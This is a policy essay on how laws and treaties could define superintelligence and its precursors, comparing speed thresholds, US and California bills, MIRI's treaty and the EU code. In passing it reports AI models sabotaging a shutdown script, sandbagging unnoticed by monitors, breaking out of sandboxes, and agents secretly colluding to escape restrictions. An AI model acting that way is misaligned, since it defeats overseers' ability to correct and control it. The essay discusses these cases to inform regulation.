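These are rough calculations, and METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is wider than the differences between them. Still, a court would have to choose a baseline before it could fine anyone. Anthropic's threshold is more exact than phrases such as "meaningful uplift", but the company and a well-informed employee of the evaluator still interpreted it differently.

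### Automation at a steady pace

A company could also automate much of its research without speeding it up. As Cotra explains, new ideas in AI get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Companies used to make up for this by hiring more people and adding computing power, which kept progress roughly steady. If AI supplied the extra labour instead, progress would stay steady even as people did a shrinking share of the work.

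Any criterion based on speed alone has a serious gap. Suppose Heron gradually takes over all the research at its company while the pace stays the same. Heron would then be designing its own successor with little human involvement, which is the situation a speed threshold is meant to detect, but the company would never cross the threshold. The criterion therefore also has to include some measure of how much of the research people still do and understand.

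### Is AI the cause?

Speed can also rise for reasons that have little to do with automation. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave four possible explanations for the model's unusually high score. The score might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after a weak period. Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. Models might have been learning general skills that carry over to longer tasks. Or AI might already have been making Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd found the first two most plausible, and noted that outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on the trend across all companies' models.

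A change of method can also speed up progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as scores for earlier kinds of model. Anyone who used the older models as the baseline could therefore find that progress had doubled in speed even if no AI research had been automated. The three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies can easily train their models. The fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

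METR could go further than Todd or Epoch AI because it had Anthropic's records. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the company's acceleration, but was much less sure about other explanations. One employee told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

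Asking researchers how much AI helps them doesn't show how much faster AI is progressing, because a large gain in their productivity produces a much smaller gain in progress. Cotra starts with a doubling of the rate of progress and works out how much more productive researchers would have to be. In Anthropic's example, fitting two years of progress into one means a combined gain of 81-fold from computing power and algorithms. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the required increase at four to nine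 times, then raises her estimate to about ten because new discoveries keep getting harder.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In earlier polls, in the spring, staff said Mythos Preview made them four times faster, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought 1.6 times was more realistic. By Todd's calculation, a gain of that size would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. An inspector using the staff's number would have reached a very different conclusion about the company from one using Greenblatt's.

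Anterola and colleagues reasonably suggest ignoring the cause of faster progress when necessary. If models improve five times as fast as before, for whatever reason, hackers and makers of biological weapons gain new abilities five times as fast, and defenders have less time to respond. A regulator could apply extra safeguards based on speed alone and investigate the cause afterwards.

Comparing a company's rate of progress with its own past rate works well for a rule that requires safeguards, but it would produce false alarms in a rule that bans precursors. A weak company could improve very quickly for a year just by copying its rivals' published methods. It would cross the threshold, while the company it copied, which is much closer to building a dangerous system, might not.

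### An alarm that sounds late

The common test can detect an acceleration only after it has happened. It requires at least three months of evidence, and at five times the normal speed those three months contain 15 months of ordinary progress. Mythos Preview's score also reflects research that people and earlier models did before it existed. The score doesn't measure how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors, and that effect is what makes it a precursor. Anterola and colleagues accept that the test lags and present this as a reason for companies to agree to it, since any company that fails is probably already moving faster than the test shows.

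Outside review takes still longer. On 5 November, METR published its judgement that the models of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, might have crossed an early warning threshold. If Anthropic was working at twice its old speed, it made about 32 weeks of ordinary progress in that time. A threshold meant to leave time for a decision would have to be set early enough to allow for this delay, which matters more as progress speeds up.

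The measurement may get harder. Two weeks after its Anthropic assessment, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). This study of publicly available models found that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Someone therefore has to keep adding harder tests to the index, and the choice of tests can affect the result.

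Forecasts could give earlier warning, and Anthropic's wording, "or expect", allows for them. But recent forecasts have been poor. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised mainly that so many specialists hadn't predicted a doubling.

### Models that outsiders can't see

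The models that speed up research most may never have been used outside the company that built them. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. That explanation became hard to defend once METR added Anthropic's recent internal models, which also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

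A regulator who waited for product launches would therefore measure the wrong models on the wrong dates. It would be better to count from the day a model became available to most of the company's employees, as METR did. If Heron's company had used it internally since March and put it on sale in September, the company could have spent six months using Heron to develop its successor before a regulator counting from the launch began her calculation.

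To apply a speed threshold, a regulator would need continuing access to a company's internal scores, its computing budget and some account of the work its AI systems do. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR much of this access for 11 weeks, but could refuse individual requests and decide what the public saw. A law could make such access compulsory and let the regulator keep the details secret, as bank examiners do. The law would also have to cover every company near the frontier, because each company's speed depends on its own models and records. METR's finding at Anthropic reveals little about Google DeepMind's speed.

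## How have bills, laws and draft treaties written the boundary?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the US Congress, combines an outcome definition, a comparison with human ability, a compute threshold and a list of precursor traits. Senator Bernie Sanders (independent, Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat, Texas) announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill carries long prison sentences, so companies, prosecutors and courts would need to know which systems it covers. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a UK bill has the same aim.

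### What counts as superintelligence

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed ban on building or deploying superintelligence. An AI system would count as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The second definition resembles MIRI's but adds disempowerment, so it also covers an AI that took permanent control and left people alive. The definition doesn't help an inspector find out whether Heron could cause extinction or take permanent control. Officials would therefore rely mostly on the comparison with humans, which is a low threshold for calling a system superintelligent.

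The sponsors' first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the bar even lower. It included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Suppose a model beats people on 45 tasks out of 100, equals them on 40 and does worse on 15. It matches or exceeds them on 85 tasks but beats them on fewer than half, so whether its maker has committed a crime could depend on whether the law says "match or exceed" or just "exceed".

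Heron would count as superintelligence either way, because it beat the best specialists on 60 tasks out of 100. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Heron would fall well short of that, because it failed 15 tasks that most trained people manage. The bill's definition of superintelligence is closer to what most researchers call AGI.

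### One trait is enough

The bill's ban on precursors is much broader. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six such characteristics. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. The ban on possession would also cover anyone who had downloaded the weights of such a model.

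People could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

Reason quotes the first trait, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and identifies hacking as another. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The sixth is probably resistance to shutdown, since the sponsors named "subverting shutdown commands" in their announcement as one of the abilities they wanted to ban.

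Current models appear to have most of these traits:

| Trait | Evidence from recent models | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | AI systems did 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision | Yes, if automating part of the process counts |
| Gets round restrictions to hack into computers | GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended browser and operating system | Yes |
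| Helps design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | OpenAI added safeguards to Astra because its test results were worrying but not conclusive | Unclear |
| Deceives humans | When researchers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without their monitors noticing | Yes, if deception on request counts |
| Modifies its own functions | AI agents that write code can change the software around them | Yes, if that software counts as part of the system |
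| Subverts shutdown commands | Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down | Probably |

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives the figure in the first row and adds that the share had been 1% five months earlier. The trait doesn't specify a percentage, so an inspector couldn't say whether or when Anthropic's models became illegal during those five months. If "automate" means doing the whole process without people, they hadn't become illegal, but if it means doing any part of the process, they probably had before the count began.

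These doubts hardly matter for Astra, because the hacking trait alone would make it illegal, but they matter much more for weaker systems. A poker program that bluffs deceives humans, and a spam filter that retrains itself on new mail modifies its own functions. A judge could exempt both by requiring proof that the trait "could lead to" superintelligence in that particular system. But the phrase doesn't limit the number of steps, so a prosecutor could trace a path to superintelligence from almost any learning program.

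The weapons trait could cover some medical software. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how researchers took a program that normally avoids toxic molecules and changed it to search for them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' chosen threshold for toxicity. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs". To keep drug-discovery programs like this one legal, the bill would need to distinguish them from tools that give meaningful help to a weapon maker, a distinction companies have struggled to make in their own policies for years.

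### The objection that today's models are already illegal

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies are developing now. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list. METR estimated a doubling in the pace of research at Anthropic, and one could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating it, but as Reason points out, "automate" has no such qualifier.

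The magazine also objects that the bill punishes systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Any rule meant to prevent an irreversible catastrophe does this, so the objection is weak. A stronger complaint is that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The phrase refers to AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, which is the danger that worries Casar most.

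Punishing recklessness could also discourage testing. In American criminal law, a person usually acts recklessly by consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. OpenAI warned in August that Astra might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. A prosecutor could use a statement like that to prove that a company knew about the risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company to test less or avoid putting its doubts in writing. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by protecting companies that stop work and report promptly.

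American courts can also strike down a criminal law as vague if ordinary people can't understand what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. Wide coverage doesn't by itself make a law vague, and a company selling a model like Astra would have fair warning. The maker of a customer-service bot that can tell a lie would have a stronger argument that the law is too vague.

### The case for stopping current work

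Stopping the companies that build today's models may be part of the bill's purpose, although Reason treats its coverage of those models as a flaw. The sponsors' first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says Sanders wants to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI". It describes a July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this.

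The sponsors also say they are holding companies to promises they have already made. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems became too dangerous to operate. Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. Casar argues that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk.

Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes two AI company employees who agree with the bill's sponsors, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe and Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, who spoke for himself. Scholz called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act on superintelligence, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Fortune considers the bill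 unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The rest of the bill is hard to explain if the sponsors do want to outlaw current models. The bill would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. A company would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before release. The department could hardly charter a company to build a model that nobody may possess, so the pause and the charters have a purpose only if some advanced models lack all six traits.

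The sponsors' summary suggests a way to reconcile these parts. The new department would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", so a company might remove the banned traits and then apply for approval. However, training a model to refuse requests doesn't remove the ability, and hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The department would also have to confirm that an ability was gone, which is the kind of result tests are worst at establishing.

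### A ban on self-improvement alone

In early November 2026, the day after METR published its findings on Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released on 11 November, he called a "skinny bill" on the subject "a really important priority" for the next Congress and thought it might win Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill.

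A narrower bill would not cover poker programs or drug discovery, but its drafters would have to write the definition that the first bill lacks. If they banned only a research loop that runs without any human help, Anthropic could comply by keeping people involved in a small part of the work. A ban on any contribution by AI to AI research would outlaw the programming assistants that most software engineers now use. The line could be drawn at many points between these two, and companies pass those points gradually as they automate more of their research. GovAI reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's systems routinely completed research and development tasks that would take its staff days.

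ControlAI, a British campaign group, tried to draw this line in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It proposed prohibiting superintelligence, AI systems that improve other AI systems at machine speed, and systems able to break out of the environment meant to contain them. "Machine speed" separates an engineer who asks a chatbot for help from an automated process that runs thousands of experiments overnight. But a company could slow the process by making a person approve each round, even if that person no longer understood what she was approving.

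The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 200 prominent people had signed when it launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026 but doesn't specify them. Its organisers' examples include a ban on AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and a ban on systems that people couldn't shut down immediately after losing control of them. The first example makes human approval the test. An inspector can check for a signed authorisation, but the signature doesn't make the resulting model any safer. If the example is read strictly, it covers any system that *could* improve itself without permission, and the inspector would have to test for that ability instead of checking for a signature.

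### Limiting the activity

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of computing power that large developers use for frontier AI research and development, avoiding the question of which models can improve themselves. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 8 December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10²⁵ FLOP. From April 2027, these developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for that research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.

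For a set period after a company last changed a model's weights, the bill would also bar the company from using the model internally to automate frontier AI research. The company could still train and evaluate the model, sell access to customers, or use it for safety and security. A model becomes this kind of precursor by helping to design a successor, so the bill restricts that use without requiring anyone to judge how good the model is at it.

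This is a large improvement for the inspector, who now has to find out what Heron's maker did with it rather than whether Heron could speed up research. The company's computers keep records of what it did. The count also starts when the weights last changed, so a company can't shorten the delay by postponing a product launch.

Both limits have gaps. Because the cap is a percentage, a company that doubles its computing power can double the amount it uses for research. The delay depends on changes to the weights, but better tools can make a model much more capable without changing them. A company could finish a model, build better software around it during the delay, and then use a far stronger system for research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill because it would provide time, which they hope to use to arrange a more durable slowdown.

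### Presuming the purpose

MIRI's draft treaty instead treats any unauthorised training above its compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developer wanted or what the model could do. A company that secretly trained a large model couldn't defend itself by saying it only wanted a better programming assistant. Some drug laws similarly presume that anyone caught with more than a certain amount intends to sell it.

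This presumption fixes the weakness in laws based on intent. But something may then legally count as an attempt at superintelligence when it plainly isn't one. Drug laws often let the accused rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the drugs were for personal use. MIRI's treaty leaves little room for such a defence, because nobody can yet prove that a large model is safe.

The treaty also restricts research, including work on more efficient training algorithms and on ways to spread training across many small, unmonitored computers. These restrictions address a precursor that a compute limit would miss, a narrow program (or a clever person) that invents better training methods. They also keep better algorithms from weakening the limit.

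But research is harder to sort than training runs. A faster way to multiply large tables of numbers would make AI training cheaper, but it would also improve weather forecasts, and the mathematician who discovered it might have no interest in AI. Governments do restrict some research, such as work on nuclear weapons design, but that field has few civilian uses and employs relatively few people. Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they would need interviews, informants and published papers to learn what people are thinking about, and a ban would reduce the number of papers.

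### Letting developers write the levels

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the only one of these texts in use. It is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

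The code's chapter on safety applies to models with systemic risk. Every signatory has to consider four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The company normally divides the risk from each danger it identifies into tiers. It must base the tiers on the model's capabilities, though it may also use other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and explains its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

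The code's requirement for an unreached tier addresses one problem with company frameworks. Once OpenAI had decided that Astra met its definition of Critical for cyberattacks, its framework had no higher level for a successor. The code would generally require a company in that position to define a higher tier or explain why tiers were unsuitable. Companies can therefore add tiers as models become more capable, but the code doesn't set a level that no model may ever pass.

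Companies also don't have to choose the same levels. Suppose two companies own identical copies of Heron. One sets its highest tier for loss of control at a model's ability to copy itself to another computer, while the other sets it at the ability to carry out sabotage undetected for a month. The first may have to keep Heron off the market while the second sells it. The AI Office could challenge the second company's choice, but it has no official tier to compare it with. This flexibility was probably needed to get companies to sign, and it lets them replace a test quickly once models become too capable for it.

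### Testing first and deciding later

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed gathering evidence before setting a boundary. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Developers would have to take part before deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and hand over its code, training data and weights if the Department of Energy asked. The penalty for deploying without taking part would be at least $1 million a day.

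The bill defines superintelligence as a system that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these features: it works autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad goals, it matches or exceeds human performance across most domains or tasks, and it can potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

Much of this wording reappears in the summary that Sanders and Casar published a year later. The earlier bill's definition requires all three features, whereas the later bill would ban a system for self-modification alone. A spam filter that retrains itself might therefore fall under the later bill, though it is well outside the earlier definition.

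The consequences differ even more. Under S. 2938, nobody goes to prison because a system meets the definition. The department would study how likely AI systems are to reach superintelligence or escape control, and would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. A vague definition does little harm there because testers would mainly use it to decide what to look for. Classified tests would give the government evidence it now lacks, although outsiders couldn't check the results.

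The duty to take part applies only when a developer provides a model to others. A company could therefore use an untested model to design its successor as long as it kept both in-house. Sanders and Casar cover internal use, and SB 27 is largely about it, which reflects how much attention had shifted to automated AI research by late 2026.

### The texts side by side

| Text | What it defines | What officials would measure | Who decides | When it applies |
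|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and six precursor traits | Abilities, plus training compute for the pause | A new federal department, prosecutors and courts | From development onwards, including possession |
| SB 27 | Very large developers and restricted research | Share of computing power, and time since the weights changed | The state of California | During research inside the company |
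| MIRI's treaty | Superintelligence, presumed above a compute limit | Chips, training compute and research topics | Member governments and treaty inspectors | Before training |
| EU Code of Practice | Four systemic risks, including loss of control | Whatever the developer's tiers specify | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Throughout the model's life, with a decision before release |
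| S. 2938 | Superintelligence, by three features | Training compute, then results of government tests | The Energy Department, and later Congress | Before release |
| ControlAI's proposals | Superintelligence and several kinds of precursor | Self-improvement and escape from containment | National regulators, and later a treaty body | From development onwards |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Examples only | Left to governments | Governments | Once they reach an agreement |

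Suppose Heron's maker, an American company that spends several billion dollars a year on research, finished training the model last week, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and wants to use it in-house before selling it. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, owning Heron would be a crime if it can hack into computers. Under MIRI's treaty, the training would have been illegal regardless of what Heron can do. S. 2938 wouldn't apply, because Heron is below its compute threshold. SB 27 would let the company sell Heron at once but make it wait before using Heron to automate research. To sell Heron in Europe under the code, the company would first have to decide how much danger is acceptable and then judge whether Heron exceeds that level.

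## Where should the boundary go when its true place is unknown?

Bills and treaties treat the same model so differently because their drafters are guessing where the danger begins. An official who doesn't know either still has to put the line somewhere. She can start by asking how much harm would result from making it too strict or too loose.

Suppose she thinks Heron has probability p of being dangerous. If she restricts it, she is wrong only if Heron is harmless. That has probability 1 − p, and the false alarm costs C, which includes the lost sales and whatever good Heron would have done. If she permits it, she is wrong with probability p, and the miss costs L. Restricting Heron is the cheaper choice on average when

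p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a miss is a thousand times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%.

| How many times worse a miss is than a false alarm | Restrict if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Under this rule, a cautious line will mostly stop harmless systems. If Heron has a 1% chance of being dangerous, it is almost certainly safe, but with the thousandfold ratio, permitting it does about ten times as much harm on average as restricting it.

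### Three numbers nobody has

To use the rule, the official needs p, and no one can estimate it for a particular model to within a factor of ten. Suppose one adviser puts it at 0.01% and another at 1%. If she trusts them equally, the average is about 0.5%, and she should restrict Heron. Wide disagreement tends to favour restriction because the high estimates dominate the average. But if she gives the second adviser only a one in twenty chance of being right, the average drops to about 0.06% and Heron is legal. The decision changes when that chance is about one in eleven, and she can't work out from Heron's test results how far to trust each adviser.

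The rule is more helpful for deciding whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A 10% chance is above the cut-off as long as extinction is more than nine times worse than going without the technology. Many people would accept that it is, even if they couldn't agree on how much worse.

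People also disagree about C and L. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that opposes Sanders and Casar's bill, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. If so, false alarms would delay those benefits. Suppose one official believes that banning Heron would delay new medicines and cause a million deaths, while another expects rival companies to supply the same medicines, so that the ban would cause only a thousand. If both count extinction as 8 billion deaths, the first should ban Heron when the chance of extinction is above one in 8,000, and the second when it is above one in 8 million.

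A low cut-off also permits more danger than it seems, because it applies to each model separately. If regulators allowed 100 models, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would cause it is about 9.5%. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Anyone who agrees and expects many models must think that missing a dangerous model is worse than a thousand false alarms.

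The harm from missing a precursor depends on whether regulators catch its dangerous successor in time. If they had a 90% chance of doing so, missing the precursor would be only a tenth as bad as missing a dangerous system, and the cut-off would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. If the system is already dangerous, regulators have no later opportunity to prevent the harm. The official therefore has to know which kind of system she has before she can choose the cut-off, which is what she needed the criterion to determine.

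The rule supports a cautious line without locating it. Officials who accept this have several ways to act without knowing the true boundary.

### Setting a low limit and revising it

MIRI's treaty sets its compute limits deliberately low and lets governments change them later. Starting low makes sense because a limit that is too strict is much easier to correct than one that is too loose. If the limit is too strict, governments can raise it, and developers will have lost some time. If it is too loose, a dangerous model may already exist. Governments would then have to control how people run that model as well as how they train new ones, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures.

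ITIF objects that the United States would give up the benefits of AI while China carried on. Scher and colleagues largely agree about a country acting alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which is why their treaty starts with both countries. Sanders and Casar also want the United States to seek agreements to stop superintelligence from being developed anywhere, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Until such agreements exist, ITIF's objection to an American ban is therefore serious. Applied to the treaty, the objection becomes a doubt about whether China would sign, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to do so.

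ITIF also calls many of the worst risks speculative, but a speculative risk can still have a probability above 0.1%. To make the case against a low limit, a critic has to argue either that the probability is tiny or that the lost benefits are enormous. ITIF gives reasons to think the benefits are large, but it gives no figure for the benefits or the risk.

How well a revisable limit works also depends on who can revise it. In MIRI's draft, a technical body would do the detailed work, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute every year, so if the two governments deadlocked, a fixed compute limit would gradually let more dangerous models through. The draft could instead lower the limit on a schedule unless both governments agreed to keep it where it was.

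Of all the approaches, this one needs the simplest written criterion at the start, because inspectors only need a quantity they can measure. Governments would need a much more demanding criterion for relaxing the limit. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and there is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Somebody would have to decide which problems count and when experts have reached a consensus. Governments would therefore still need a definition that is hard to write, but they could write it after more research.

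### Making the developer prove safety

A government could instead forbid every advanced system until its developer shows that it is safe. The developer would submit a safety case, and the government would issue a licence if the argument held up. This would make the inspector's work easier, because she could refuse a licence after finding one serious flaw in the company's argument, without having to work out how Heron could cause a catastrophe.

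The official still needs to know how good the argument has to be. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would bar developers from deploying their models until they met criteria set by a new testing programme. Congress would therefore create the licence first and leave officials to write the criterion. If the standard were "the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%", the company would need the same estimate that the official couldn't make, and would have a financial reason to keep it low.

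Someone also has to check the company's evidence. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an outside audit of an AI company could provide. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues don't think the third or fourth is feasible yet. An inspector who approved Heron today would be trusting its maker to some extent, which is a poor basis for an irreversible decision.

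Her approval could also go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A licence could work the same way. If Heron's safety case assumed no internet access, the licence would end the day someone connected Heron to the internet.

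This would amount to a ban on some models, since tests are so bad at showing that a highly capable model lacks an ability. Supporters of a ban wouldn't object to that. But a safety case can also rest on how a company uses a model. Heron's maker might not be able to prove that Heron can't sabotage its successor, but it could show that Heron has no access to the computers that train it. This argument becomes less convincing as models get better at finding ways around such barriers.

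Licences also cost money. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favours light regulation, objected to a proposal for the Energy Department to certify and license AI. It argued that established developers might cope with the cost, but their products would fall behind those from countries without it, and start-ups would suffer even more. A regulator could protect start-ups by exempting small developers or small training runs, but it would then need a rule about who needs a licence, which is the kind of boundary that the burden of proof was supposed to replace.

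### Permitting only what is clearly narrow

It's often easier to recognise something harmless than to say where danger begins. A commenter on Hernández's post pointed out that anyone can tell that many objects aren't nuclear weapons without knowing how to build one. Anything made to a 1925 design isn't a nuclear weapon, and neither is anything made of wood or paper. A list of such rules would clear nearly everything in a house, including the glass of tap water if the list had a rule for drinks.

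An AI law could work from a similar list. It might permit programs that predict protein shapes, drive cars or forecast the weather, and forbid any other large system until someone added its category to the list. Another commenter suggested allowing systems trained only on verifiably safe data, such as protein structures. MIRI's treaty uses lists in two ways. It makes exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars, and it requires larger training runs to use only approved techniques. If inspectors found a company using an unlisted technique, they would have evidence of forbidden research without having to judge whether the technique was dangerous.

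The loss of benefits is greatest for general-purpose systems. A chatbot that can draft letters, explain a medical test and fix a program doesn't belong in any narrow category, yet such systems are the most widely used. ITIF's complaint about lost benefits therefore applies especially to a permitted list. Scher and colleagues reply that their treaty would let people keep using current AI, so people would lose only future improvements. That loss could still be large. A better protein program would be legal, but a general scientific assistant that proposed the experiment, wrote the code and interpreted the results would not.

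Narrow systems aren't always harmless. The narrow drug-discovery program that proposed thousands of toxic molecules couldn't have taken control of the future. But a program that only invented better training methods would be just as narrow, and it could help build a system that did take control. The list would therefore have to leave out AI research as a field, however specialised the program. Whoever writes the list would need some theory of precursors, but only to choose categories, which is easier than judging every model.

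This approach needs a definition of "narrow" as its written criterion. Without one, Heron's maker could describe Heron as a program for predicting text, which sounds like a single task.

### Leaving each case to experts

A committee could decide which systems and research projects are too general. MIRI's treaty would give much of this task to its technical body. When TsviBT asked whether the plan was basically to have a committee decide what counts as AGI research and ban it, a member of the drafting team replied that they had no good answers yet about the details.

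TsviBT had offered some possible tests, which he called bad ideas meant to prompt better ones:

- The developer must declare a specific task, such as driving or predicting how proteins interact. Predicting text would be too broad.
- The developer must show by "lesion experiments" that the system depends on knowledge of its own field.
- If other researchers can copy the system into another field and it works well there, it is banned.
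- If testers can use the system to do all of several named things, it is banned.
- The developer must explain why the research is promising, and the reasons must be specific to the field.

Lesion experiments come from neuroscience, where researchers learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what fails when it is damaged. The committee might remove what a protein program has learned about amino acids. If its predictions became much less accurate, the program would seem to depend on biology. If Heron lost the same knowledge, it would get worse at biology but still write software.

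Copying a system into another field is also a clever test, but its result depends on whether "system" means the trained program or its basic design. A trained protein program would be useless at driving a car, so it would pass. But some of the best protein programs use versions of the transformer, the basic design of language models, which works well in many fields. If the committee tested the design, it would ban those protein programs too. A developer could also cheat in a lesion experiment by building a general system that shuts down whenever it loses a certain file of biological facts. Experts would probably notice such a crude trick, and that ability is the main advantage of a committee over a fixed rule.

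TsviBT worried that the committee would face heavy pressure to loosen the restrictions and could easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary when it hadn't. Brundage and colleagues propose protections for auditors that would also suit a committee. They would make auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They also want a separate body to oversee the auditors and be able to revoke their accreditation.

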